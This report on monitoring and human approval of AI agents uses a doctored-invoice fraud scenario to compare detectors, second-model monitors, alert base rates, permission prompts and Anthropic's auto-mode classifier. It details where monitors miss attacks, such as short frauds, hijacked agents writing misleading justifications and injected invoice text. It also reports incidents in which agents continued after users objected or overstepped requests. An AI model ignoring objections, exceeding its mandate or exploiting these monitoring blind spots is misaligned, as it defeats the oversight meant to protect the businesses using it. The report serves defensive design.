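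Partnership on AI proposes three factors for deciding how much monitoring an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and its "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. Affordances such as persistent memory and freedom to choose and combine tools call for more monitoring. The report counts financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible, so the invoice agent's emails to suppliers would need attention as well as its payments.

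The report also recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. For the invoice agent, a check before payment could compare account numbers, and a check across steps could detect that the agent changed a supplier's bank details just after reading an outside email.

### Fixed thresholds

IMDA describes three ways to generate alerts: fixed thresholds, anomaly detection, and agents that monitor other agents. A fixed threshold might raise an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats a tool call too many times within a set period.

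Thresholds are inexpensive and easy to explain, but someone has to choose them. Suppose the invoice agent normally changes the bank details of two suppliers a day and has never changed more than six, so the manufacturer sets an alert at ten. A hijacked agent would trigger the alert if it tried to change 50 accounts, but not if it changed only one. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold to one, clerks will get an alert for every genuine change.

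A rule that checks the content of an action can work better than one that counts actions. For example, if the monitor compares the account in each payment with the account in the ledger, it can catch the first diverted payment, unless the agent has already altered the ledger.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested exact checks of this sort. The preprint draws on 2,823 recorded agent runs, mostly with small language models. One check recalculated the agent's reported total from its tool results and caught 60% of failed runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised this to 96%. The checks flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, a statistical detector caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. On 120 later runs, the exact checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs.

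These tasks had a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls, which many office tasks lack. A perfect score on 63 healthy runs also doesn't rule out false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 4.6%, a tester would still see none in 63 runs about one time in 20. A 4.6% rate would be tolerable for an agent that handles 20 invoices a day, but not for one that handles 20,000.

Madhulika Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's safety programme, argues that constraints on agents assume people can predict failures, and that monitoring is there for the failures they can't. Her argument applies less well to monitoring with fixed thresholds because, like constraints, these catch only what people anticipated when they set them.

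### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what normal behaviour looks like and flags departures from it. It does not need examples of failure, which is useful when an agent has rarely failed.

Dubey's main detector learns from healthy runs to predict each step from the steps before it. It uses measurements of the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the action taken, including how long it took and whether it produced an error. The gap between prediction and reality is the step's surprise. One surprising step may be harmless, so the detector adds up surprise over time:

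*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* − *κ*)

Here *zₜ* is the surprise at step *t* in standardised units, and *κ* is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The detector raises an alarm when *Sₜ* exceeds a threshold *θ*. The deployer tests the detector on healthy runs and sets *θ* so that only a small share of them, such as 5%, would trigger an alarm.

For example, suppose *κ* is 0.5, *θ* is 5, and the invoice agent begins to drift from its task, so that every step has a surprise of 1.5. The total grows by 1 at each step and passes 5 at the sixth. A simpler detector triggered only by a single step with a surprise of 3 would never raise an alarm. Dubey's version adds less than a millisecond to each step, so a deployer could run it on everything.

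The abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that 71% of failures were detected, with a 5% allowance for false alarms. That is an average, and detection varied widely by type of failure. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the detector caught 48% to 100% of cases in which the agent got stuck in a loop, 17% to 100% of cases in which tool errors multiplied, and at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. A loop looks unusual from the outside, but an agent that works smoothly from a false document, such as the doctored invoice, looks much like one that works from a true document.

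The detector also needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey tested it on AFTraj-2K, other researchers' collection of agent runs, in which 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of failures, no better than flagging runs at random. It caught 51% when at least nine steps remained after the first sign of trouble. An agent can read an invoice and draft a payment in two or three steps, so this type of detector would often flag the problem too late.

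Changing the model can make an anomaly detector useless. Dubey calibrated a detector on one small model and applied it to another doing the same task. It flagged 75% of healthy runs and distinguished failed runs from healthy ones little better than chance. After being recalibrated on the second model's healthy runs, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 88% of the time. IMDA lists model updates and tool modifications among the changes that should trigger a review, and that review could include recalibrating the monitor.

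Even a well-calibrated detector treats the behaviour it learned from as normal, so it would not flag an invoice agent that had always settled large suppliers' disputes first. The Five Eyes agencies similarly warn that when attackers use a trusted agent's identity, detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss the deception until another anomaly confirms it.

### A second model as monitor

A language model can read the agent's transcript and use context to judge whether the agent's actions make sense. A payment of €3,200 to an active supplier passes a spending-threshold check and looks statistically ordinary, but a model might notice that the new account number came from the invoice and that Ana never mentioned it. Nobody has to write a rule for that situation beforehand.

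According to Dubey, judging every step with a second model costs more than running the agent. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of deployment, which are already large. A deployer can save money by running a cheap detector on every step and calling the second model only when the detector flags something suspicious.

How well this works depends on the second model's accuracy. Dubey initially assumed that it would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. When Dubey tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts, it caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. With the measured rates, the combined system recovered 43% of detections instead of the expected 82%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, cheap model when Google released it in 2025, so a leading model of late 2026 may do much better. Deployers still need to measure their own monitors, because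 even plausible assumptions about accuracy can be badly wrong, as they were here.

| Method | What it would catch in the invoice agent | What it would miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on counts or amounts | 50 changes of bank details in an hour | One fraudulent change | Sensible limits |
| Exact check on content | A payment account that differs from the ledger | A failure nobody wrote a check for | A trustworthy record to compare with |
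| Anomaly detection | Repeated queries, a growing run of errors | A short fraud that looks like ordinary work | Healthy runs, and recalibration after changes |
| Second model | An instruction that came from the invoice and not from Ana | Errors that look reasonable to the model, or text that hijacks it too | Money, time and a measured error rate |

### Why rare harm makes alerts hard to use

A monitor with low error rates can still produce alerts that are almost all false. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

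| | Actions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,090 |

Only 90 of about 5,090 alerts are real, or 1.8%. The false alarms dominate because the monitor has 10,000 times as many opportunities to be wrong about a harmless action as to be right about a harmful one. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

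*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would raise the share of real alerts only to 2%. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless actions.

If a clerk needs three minutes to review an alert, 5,090 alerts take about 255 hours, a full day's work for 32 people. After 50 false alarms in a row, a clerk may well dismiss the next alert without reading it closely. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and too many alerts can cause both problems. If the company instead pauses every flagged action automatically, it interrupts about 5,000 legitimate actions a day.

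False alarms accumulate over a long task, just as an agent's mistakes do. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% per step and errors are independent, a healthy run of 20 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. A vendor's claimed rate therefore means little unless the customer knows whether it applies to each step or to the whole run. Dubey's main results are for whole runs.

One remedy is to apply the monitor only where harm is concentrated. Suppose payments make up 10,000 of the million actions but half of the harmful ones. If the company applied the same monitor only to payments, it would get 45 true alerts and about 50 false ones, few enough for one person to review. It would need a different safeguard for the other 50 harmful actions. This calculation supports IMDA's advice to prioritise high-risk activities.

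These figures are illustrative. Deployers seldom know how often their agents cause harm, and without that number they can't calculate in advance what share of alerts will be real. They can measure that share afterwards by having people review a random sample of alerts. Finding out what the monitor misses is harder, because people have to review actions that raised no alert. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no harmful actions.

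### Choosing a response

IMDA asks deployers to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A person can review a low-priority alert at a scheduled time. A high-priority alert may require halting the agent until someone has assessed it. For a catastrophic malfunction or compromise, IMDA suggests terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. The manufacturer could have a clerk review repeated ledger queries on Friday afternoon but immediately hold a payment to an unfamiliar account.

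This scheme addresses the problem of rare harm by directing human attention to where a missed alert would do the most damage. It also allows different thresholds for different actions. The manufacturer can tolerate a high rate of false alarms about payments over €50,000, since there are few such payments and each is worth a phone call, but only a very low rate about price lookups.

Partnership on AI's three factors apply earlier, when a deployer decides how much monitoring to build. An agent that writes staff biographies in a test environment may need little. IMDA's grades then determine the response when the monitor finds something. A company can use both. The two overlap and are related, since the first version of IMDA's framework, from January 2026, lists the Partnership on AI report among its further resources.

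The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise broader monitoring that covers all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and uses rules or behavioural baselines to trigger alerts or pauses. They also recommend having a separate agent check new tasks against policy before work begins, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Automatic restriction is useful when an alert is too weak a response but stopping the agent entirely is unnecessary. For example, after a suspicious change of bank details, the invoice agent could lose permission to draft payments but continue to match invoices to orders.

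Broad coverage finds more kinds of failure but also generates more alerts. The agencies tell organisations to prioritise high-risk incidents, including those in which a safeguard triggered or a person refused an action. They give less detail than Singapore's IMDA on matching each alert to a response, so a company that follows their advice on coverage would benefit from adding IMDA's grades.

The evidence for these recommendations is mostly indirect. Partnership on AI argues from safety-critical industries, where it finds that failure detection can reduce harm, and calls for substantial research on how to design and evaluate detection for agents. Designers will find it harder to set a threshold that separates faults from ordinary work for an office agent than for an aircraft engine, because the agent lacks the engine's known physical limits and long record of failures.

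### Several monitors and shared errors

The Five Eyes agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems. How much a second monitor helps depends on how independent its errors are from the first's. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, the pair misses 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same actions, the pair still misses 20%. Most pairs will fall in between. For example, if the second monitor misses half of the actions that the first one missed, the pair misses 10%.

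Monitors that share a weakness make some of the same errors. Two copies of the same model will tend to accept the same false explanation. Two different models that read the same incomplete log will both miss a missing account number. For the invoice agent, a more useful pair would be a model that reads the transcript and a conventional program that compares payments with the bank's records.

The company also has to decide whether one alarm is enough. In the earlier example of a million actions, two independent monitors that each detect 80% of harm and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless actions would give these results.

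| Arrangement | Harmful actions flagged, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Alert if either monitor flags an action | 96 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Alert only if both flag it | 64 | about 25 | 72% |

Requiring both monitors to flag an action leaves only 25 false alarms but lets 36 harmful actions through. The low number of false alarms depends heavily on the monitors making errors independently. If unusual but legitimate bulk payments confuse both, there will be many more false alarms. A company could combine the arrangements by pausing an action when both monitors flag it and logging it for later review when only one does.

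Dubey found evidence that very different monitors can complement each other. In one set of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent's working material was corrupted. The statistical detector caught every case of corrupted material. The two monitors made the same errors less often than they would have if their errors were independent. But in other sets of runs, the detector nearly always missed wrong documents, so a deployer can't assume that this pair will catch every kind of bad material.

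A deployer can test for overlap by planting harmful test cases. The manufacturer could plant 100 and count how many each monitor misses and how many both miss. If each monitor misses 20 and 4 of those are the same cases, their errors look independent, whereas 15 shared misses would suggest that the second monitor adds little. The planted cases need to include several types of failure, since two monitors' errors can look independent on loops but overlap on forged documents. Agents and attackers may also find ways to evade a monitor, and the agencies advise testing for this regularly.

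### Reading the agent's reasoning

A tool call shows a monitor what an agent is about to do, and the agent's written reasoning may show why. The invoice agent might write that it will use the new bank details on the invoice instead of those in the ledger. A monitor that reads this can raise an alert before the agent drafts a payment.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend flagging discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. They also want operators to compare the agent's current objective with the approved one before it acts. How much the comparison reveals depends on what the agent writes:

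- The agent writes that it will use the ledger's account, then pays the account ending in 4417. The statement and action conflict, so the monitor raises an alert.
- The agent writes that it has checked 4417 against the ledger, then pays that account. The statement matches the payment, so the monitor, like an investigator, would also have to look for the ledger query.
- The agent writes that the supplier has changed banks, then pays 4417. The statement and the action agree because the agent accepted the false information. A monitor has to judge whether the reasoning itself is sound.

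Comparing an agent's words with its actions is therefore better at catching inconsistency than an agent that is consistently wrong. The doctored invoice would probably produce the third case.

An agent's written reasoning is not always accurate, so a monitor that reads a plausible justification for a payment may be less likely to flag it than one that sees only the account numbers. The deployer can check this by running the same test cases through the monitor with and without the reasoning.

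Another difficulty is that a manufacturer that rents its agent may not see the agent's reasoning at all. Developers that hold a model's weights can examine the numerical activity inside it, and Dubey accepts that this works better than watching from outside. Most deployers can't do this, but they can usually see what their own tools returned. In four of Dubey's sets of runs, the statistical detector ranked failures just as well without measurements of the model's uncertainty, so structured tool results were enough for that method.

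Models differ in "monitorability", developers' term for how readily a monitor can recognise misbehaviour from what it can observe of a model, such as its reasoning and actions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A deployer that relies on reading an agent's reasoning should therefore retest its monitor before moving to a new model, even if the new model does the task better.

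### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI has published results from monitoring the coding agents that its employees use. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes the monitoring as one of the first large-scale efforts to observe agents in live use. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and flags actions that depart from what the user wanted or violate company policy.

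SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the system covered tens of millions of coding trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and teams responsible for safety oversight and security incidents reviewed them. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff trying to provoke bad behaviour.

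About 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day, which a small team can review properly. If there were 20 million trajectories, about 1 in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them would have produced 100,000 false alerts. OpenAI's result suggests that a capable model whose findings are filtered by severity can avoid the large number of false alarms in the earlier example.

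There can't have been more false alarms at that level than alerts, but the alert count doesn't separate false alarms from real problems. The deliberate tests also add true alerts that would not occur in ordinary work, so a company's own monitor could produce a lower proportion of useful alerts.

A monitor that misses many incidents would also raise few alerts, so evidence on detection matters more than a low alert count. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found further incidents. Comparing the monitor with employees' reports is a sensible test, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If the monitor flagged all of 10 reported cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 reported cases, the limit would be about 3%.

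Employees and the monitor may also overlook the same things. Employees will probably report an agent that deletes the wrong folder, but they may never notice a small, unnecessary change deep in a large program. If the monitor also tends to miss subtle changes, its perfect record on reported cases will overstate how well it catches the others. A more accurate estimate would also need planted cases or a careful review of trajectories that neither employees nor the monitor flagged.

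OpenAI's monitor reviewed actions after the agents had taken them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that lower latency would make the monitor more useful for security and could eventually allow checks before an action. An alert after the action may come early enough for code that another engineer will review before release, but by then the bank could already have sent the invoice agent's payment.

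## Human approval of agent actions

The manager who approved the diverted €3,200 payment could have stopped it, but she saw nothing on her screen that suggested a problem. Most of the frameworks recommend approval checkpoints, where an agent must wait for a person's consent, for actions with serious consequences. Experiments suggest that people at these checkpoints miss many errors, including obvious ones.

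### How a checkpoint works

When the invoice agent requests a payment, a program outside the model holds the tool call and checks whether it needs approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes (such as editing sensitive data), irreversible (such as permanently deleting a file), or unusual (such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median). It also suggests requiring approval when the user has asked to be consulted, for instance about purchases above a certain amount.

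The program then sends the reviewer a request. IMDA recommends keeping it short and making the risk clear, instead of attaching long logs. Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use CodeBuddy, a coding agent that explains complex commands in plain language. Before a database backup, for example, it tells the engineer where the copy will go and that the original will not change.

A hijacked agent can write an explanation that misleads the reviewer, and a short request can leave out the one fact that matters. A payment request should show the account the agent wants to pay beside the account in the ledger, and the program that displays the request should fetch the ledger's account number itself rather than rely on the agent for it.

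For a simple action, the reviewer can approve or reject it. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent carries it out, and requiring a written justification for decisions on high-risk actions. Approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If the manager approves a payment to the account ending in 9052 and the agent then submits one to the account ending in 4417, the program should refuse it. To check for this, the program can store a fingerprint of the approved tool call and compare it with the fingerprint of the call the agent makes.

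In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, CodeBuddy can prompt the user for approval again.

A refusal also has to take effect outside the model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, covers 42 cases in which agents with relatively little autonomy went wrong and intervention failed. In 25 of them, the agent received the user's objection but continued or escalated its mistaken actions. The manager's refusal should therefore block the payment at the bank connection, and the program should check whether the agent tries again with two payments of €1,600.

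IMDA advises denying an action if nobody answers the approval request or if no approval policy covers the action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want agents to stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. Under this rule, a company may pay a supplier late while the manager is on holiday, so it needs a deputy who can approve payments.

### Plans, single actions and finished work

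A person can review an agent's plan before it starts, each significant action as it comes up, or the finished work.

If Ana reviews the invoice agent's plan, she may notice that it leaves out checking the ledger. She can correct this once instead of watching every action. But the agent writes the plan before it opens the invoice, so the plan can't show that the agent will later copy a fraudulent account number.

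A reviewer who approves each payment individually sees the actual amount and account, but only one request at a time. Ten payments to the same new account might each look reasonable even if their total is suspicious.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards lets someone examine the whole job without delaying it, which suits actions that are easy to reverse. At Dayos, the automation firm that sorts IT requests by risk, the agent resets passwords without approval and staff audit its actions biweekly, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. If an agent makes a wrong payment, a later audit may only document the loss, not recover the money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise agents while they work.

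### What the frameworks agree on and where they differ

IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies both recommend human approval before an agent takes actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. IMDA adds payments and final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law. In one of its case studies, the recruitment software company X0PA leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters and hiring managers.

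IMDA counts sending messages as irreversible, so its rule on irreversible actions, taken literally, would require 200 approvals a day for an agent that sends suppliers 200 routine emails. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility together. On that basis, the manufacturer could let the agent acknowledge receipt of an invoice but require approval before it accepts a higher price.

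The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent might not ask if it mistook a dangerous action for a safe one, or if a hijacker had instructed it not to. The agent can still ask more often than the rules require. The agencies also advise operators to test whether an agent can get around human approval. For actions with moderate stakes, they accept agreement among several agents instead of human approval.

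IMDA gives users a larger role by suggesting that organisations let them add their own limits to those the organisation sets, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. This fits the agencies' rule as long as users can only make the limits stricter. Tencent also lets users and organisations choose looser settings for low-risk projects, which reduces interruptions but relies on them to judge the risk correctly.

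IMDA also recommends regular audits of approvals. Deployers can track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Very few rejections or very fast responses may mean reviewers are approving actions without reading them. IMDA attributes this partly to alert fatigue, in which frequent requests wear down attention, and partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. It wants reviewers to know how agents commonly fail and to have enough expertise to recognise errors in the work.

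### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people improves an agent's work and helps them judge when to trust it. The researchers recruited 347 people online and kept 248 for the analysis, after excluding those who failed attention checks and four whose plans were mostly of low quality. Each participant worked on six everyday tasks. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved. It wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

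The researchers divided the participants into four groups: one had no involvement, one reviewed each action, one could edit the plan, and one reviewed each action and could also edit the plan. Those who reviewed actions could let the agent proceed, give it feedback and have it try again, or specify a different action.

The table shows the percentage of participants in each arrangement whose task ended with the correct result.

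| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Reviewed actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
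| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Participants' involvement made no significant difference on average, but it mattered in three of the tasks. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Participants could fix this by editing the plan, but few managed to. In the travel task, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and participants who reviewed its actions could correct it. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and participants who edited it often made it worse.

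The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four arrangements. Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and arrangement, while 81% to 97% trusted a correct one. They trusted most plans, good or bad, so the 50% average mainly reflects that half the plans were good. Participants who had more experience with automated assistants were slightly worse at judging the agent's results.

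Of the 124 participants who could intervene in the agent's actions, 114 changed at least one. Being involved took effort, and editing plans affected participants' mental load, time pressure and frustration.

GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A newer agent would probably write fewer flawed plans, so reviewers would have less to fix and more good plans that they could make worse. The participants also had little at stake beyond a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. An accounts clerk might check a payment from her employer's bank account more carefully.

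### How people answer Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

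The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is paying attention. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and a careless one approves 100%. The rejection rate, which IMDA suggests tracking, has the same limitation, because a low rate may result from an inattentive reviewer or a reliable agent.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

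The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with alert fatigue, although testers who saw many prompts may also have worked differently from the others. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers also added little to the automated check. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had made errors independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

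These results may understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no real project to protect. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that works longer without interruption. But users' settings suggest that many dislike the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

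### The automated check that replaced the prompts

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, sends riskier actions to a second model, called a classifier, before they run. Ordinary rules allow harmless actions such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier. The classifier compares every other action with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to allow a dangerous action. Auto mode also withholds the contents of files and web pages from the classifier because they might contain a prompt injection.

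The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly flags anything that might be dangerous, and the second reasons more carefully about what the first flagged. In tests Anthropic described when it introduced auto mode, the second stage removed most false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions.

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
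| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The sample has only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for such actions could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

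Some of the 52 cases are in the set because an employee refused the action, so an attentive person can catch at least some actions that go beyond a request. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who carefully reviews every action may be less safe after switching to auto mode. The 89% catch rate in the later experiment was for clearly dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often actions are caught when consent is ambiguous.

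When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, in which no attack on its newest models succeeded in auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models with the safeguards off, so there were almost no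 successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several types of subscription in August. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which matches the Five Eyes advice on high-impact actions. Auto mode does not enforce this review, because the classifier can allow such an action when it rates the action as authorised by the user.

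### Newer studies of supervision, and older ones of automation

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that human involvement helps only if people can both find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. In the incidents where agents ignored users' objections, users had noticed the problem but could not react effectively. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines cases where people fail to find the problem.

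Researchers observed 36 people supervising agents that wrote code containing hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some had useful evidence and misread it. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding the defects varied substantially. An auditor who counted clicks or asked reviewers how confident they felt would have learned little about how many defects they were catching.

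The same could happen with invoices. A clerk might confirm the amount, check that the goods arrived and confidently approve the payment, but miss the fraud because she never compared the account numbers.

Researchers have long studied automation bias in settings such as aviation and medicine. In a review of earlier work on people and AI, He and colleagues report that most people trust systems they believe to be accurate, and that explanations can make a system seem more competent than it is. People can also stop using a system that would have helped them after seeing it make an error. This research makes it plausible that a clerk who has approved 500 correct payments will check the next one less carefully.

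It is less certain how far this research applies to agents. Much of it concerns systems that give a single piece of advice in a fixed form, whereas an agent proposes a series of actions and writes its own justification for them. A pilot can check an automated warning against other instruments and trains for equipment failures, while a clerk may have only the agent's account of what it did and no training in how agents fail. These differences could make the problem worse with agents, although a clerk usually has time to phone a supplier and a pilot may have only seconds to decide.

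*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, finds that most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Neither kind measures how many harmful actions an accounts department stops over a year.

### Fewer and better-chosen checkpoints

Defenders of human approval can reply that these results count against badly designed checkpoints, and that people would do better with fewer requests, limited to decisions that matter. The drop in the testers' catch rate after 50 prompts supports this, as does the behavior of Claude Code's users, who reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

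The higher rejection rate for plans shows that people engage with them, but not that they catch errors. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment often made good plans worse by editing them.

An agent can also ask for help itself. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes CowPilot, a web agent that asks a person for help when it gets stuck, which improved its overall performance at completing tasks. This is less reassuring about fraud, because an agent fooled by a doctored invoice would not get stuck and so would not ask for help.

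None of these studies compares many checkpoints with a few on the same set of actions, so the case for fewer checkpoints is still indirect. The testers also performed poorly early in their sessions, which suggests that reducing the number of approval requests would not be enough and that their content has to change too.

For the manufacturer, software could compare every payment with the ledger and let the matching ones through up to a fixed limit. If 3 of 200 payments a day go to an account that differs from the ledger, the manager gets 3 approval requests. Each request shows both account numbers and the document that the new account number came from, and she cannot approve it until she has phoned the supplier on a known number and recorded the answer. This requires her to obtain the evidence that the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to produce. The process would still miss a fraud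 in which the ledger was wrong, so changes to the ledger need the same check.

The manufacturer can test this arrangement as Anthropic tested its prompts, by occasionally planting a fraudulent request that does nothing if someone approves it. The test has to continue for some time, because catching every one of a few planted requests is only weak evidence that the manager is reliable, as it would be for a monitor.

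## Widening an agent's autonomy in stages

If the manager approves every payment for three months without finding a fault, the manufacturer will probably ask whether she still needs to approve them all. One way to decide is staged trust, in which the deployer starts an agent with little access and autonomy, then widens both in steps as evidence of good behaviour accumulates. Most of the frameworks recommend some version of this but give little guidance on how much evidence a step requires.

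### Four stages for the invoice agent

Suppose the manufacturer pays 200 invoices a day, half of them for less than €500. It could move the invoice agent through four stages. The limits and run counts are illustrative, and the calculations behind them appear later.

| Stage | Permissions | Evidence required to enter | Who decides | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Reads invoices, orders and the ledger, and reports to Ana | Correct results on past invoices in a sandbox, including planted frauds | Head of accounts and risk owner | An attempt to use a system outside its task |
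| 2. Drafting | Also drafts payments, which a clerk checks and releases | 300 invoices in a row on which its report matched a clerk's separate work | Head of accounts and risk owner | A draft with the wrong account, or a duplicate |
| 3. Small payments | Also releases payments of up to €500 to accounts already in the ledger, up to €20,000 a day | 3,000 drafts without a serious error, and no planted fraud that succeeds | Finance director and risk owner | Any wrong payment, or a new model or tool |
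| 4. Larger payments | Releases payments of up to €5,000 on the same conditions | 30,000 small payments without a serious error | Finance director and risk owner | Any wrong payment, or a new model or tool |

Before each stage begins, the manufacturer should define what counts as a serious error, such as paying the wrong account, paying the wrong amount or paying the same invoice twice. Otherwise someone who wants the agent to advance may decide afterwards that an error wasn't serious.

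Two people must approve a promotion, but software can demote the agent without approval, because promoting an unreliable agent can lose the manufacturer money it never recovers, while demoting a reliable one takes up some clerks' time. The risk owner should not be the person whose department saves money when the agent is promoted.

### How the frameworks arrange the stages

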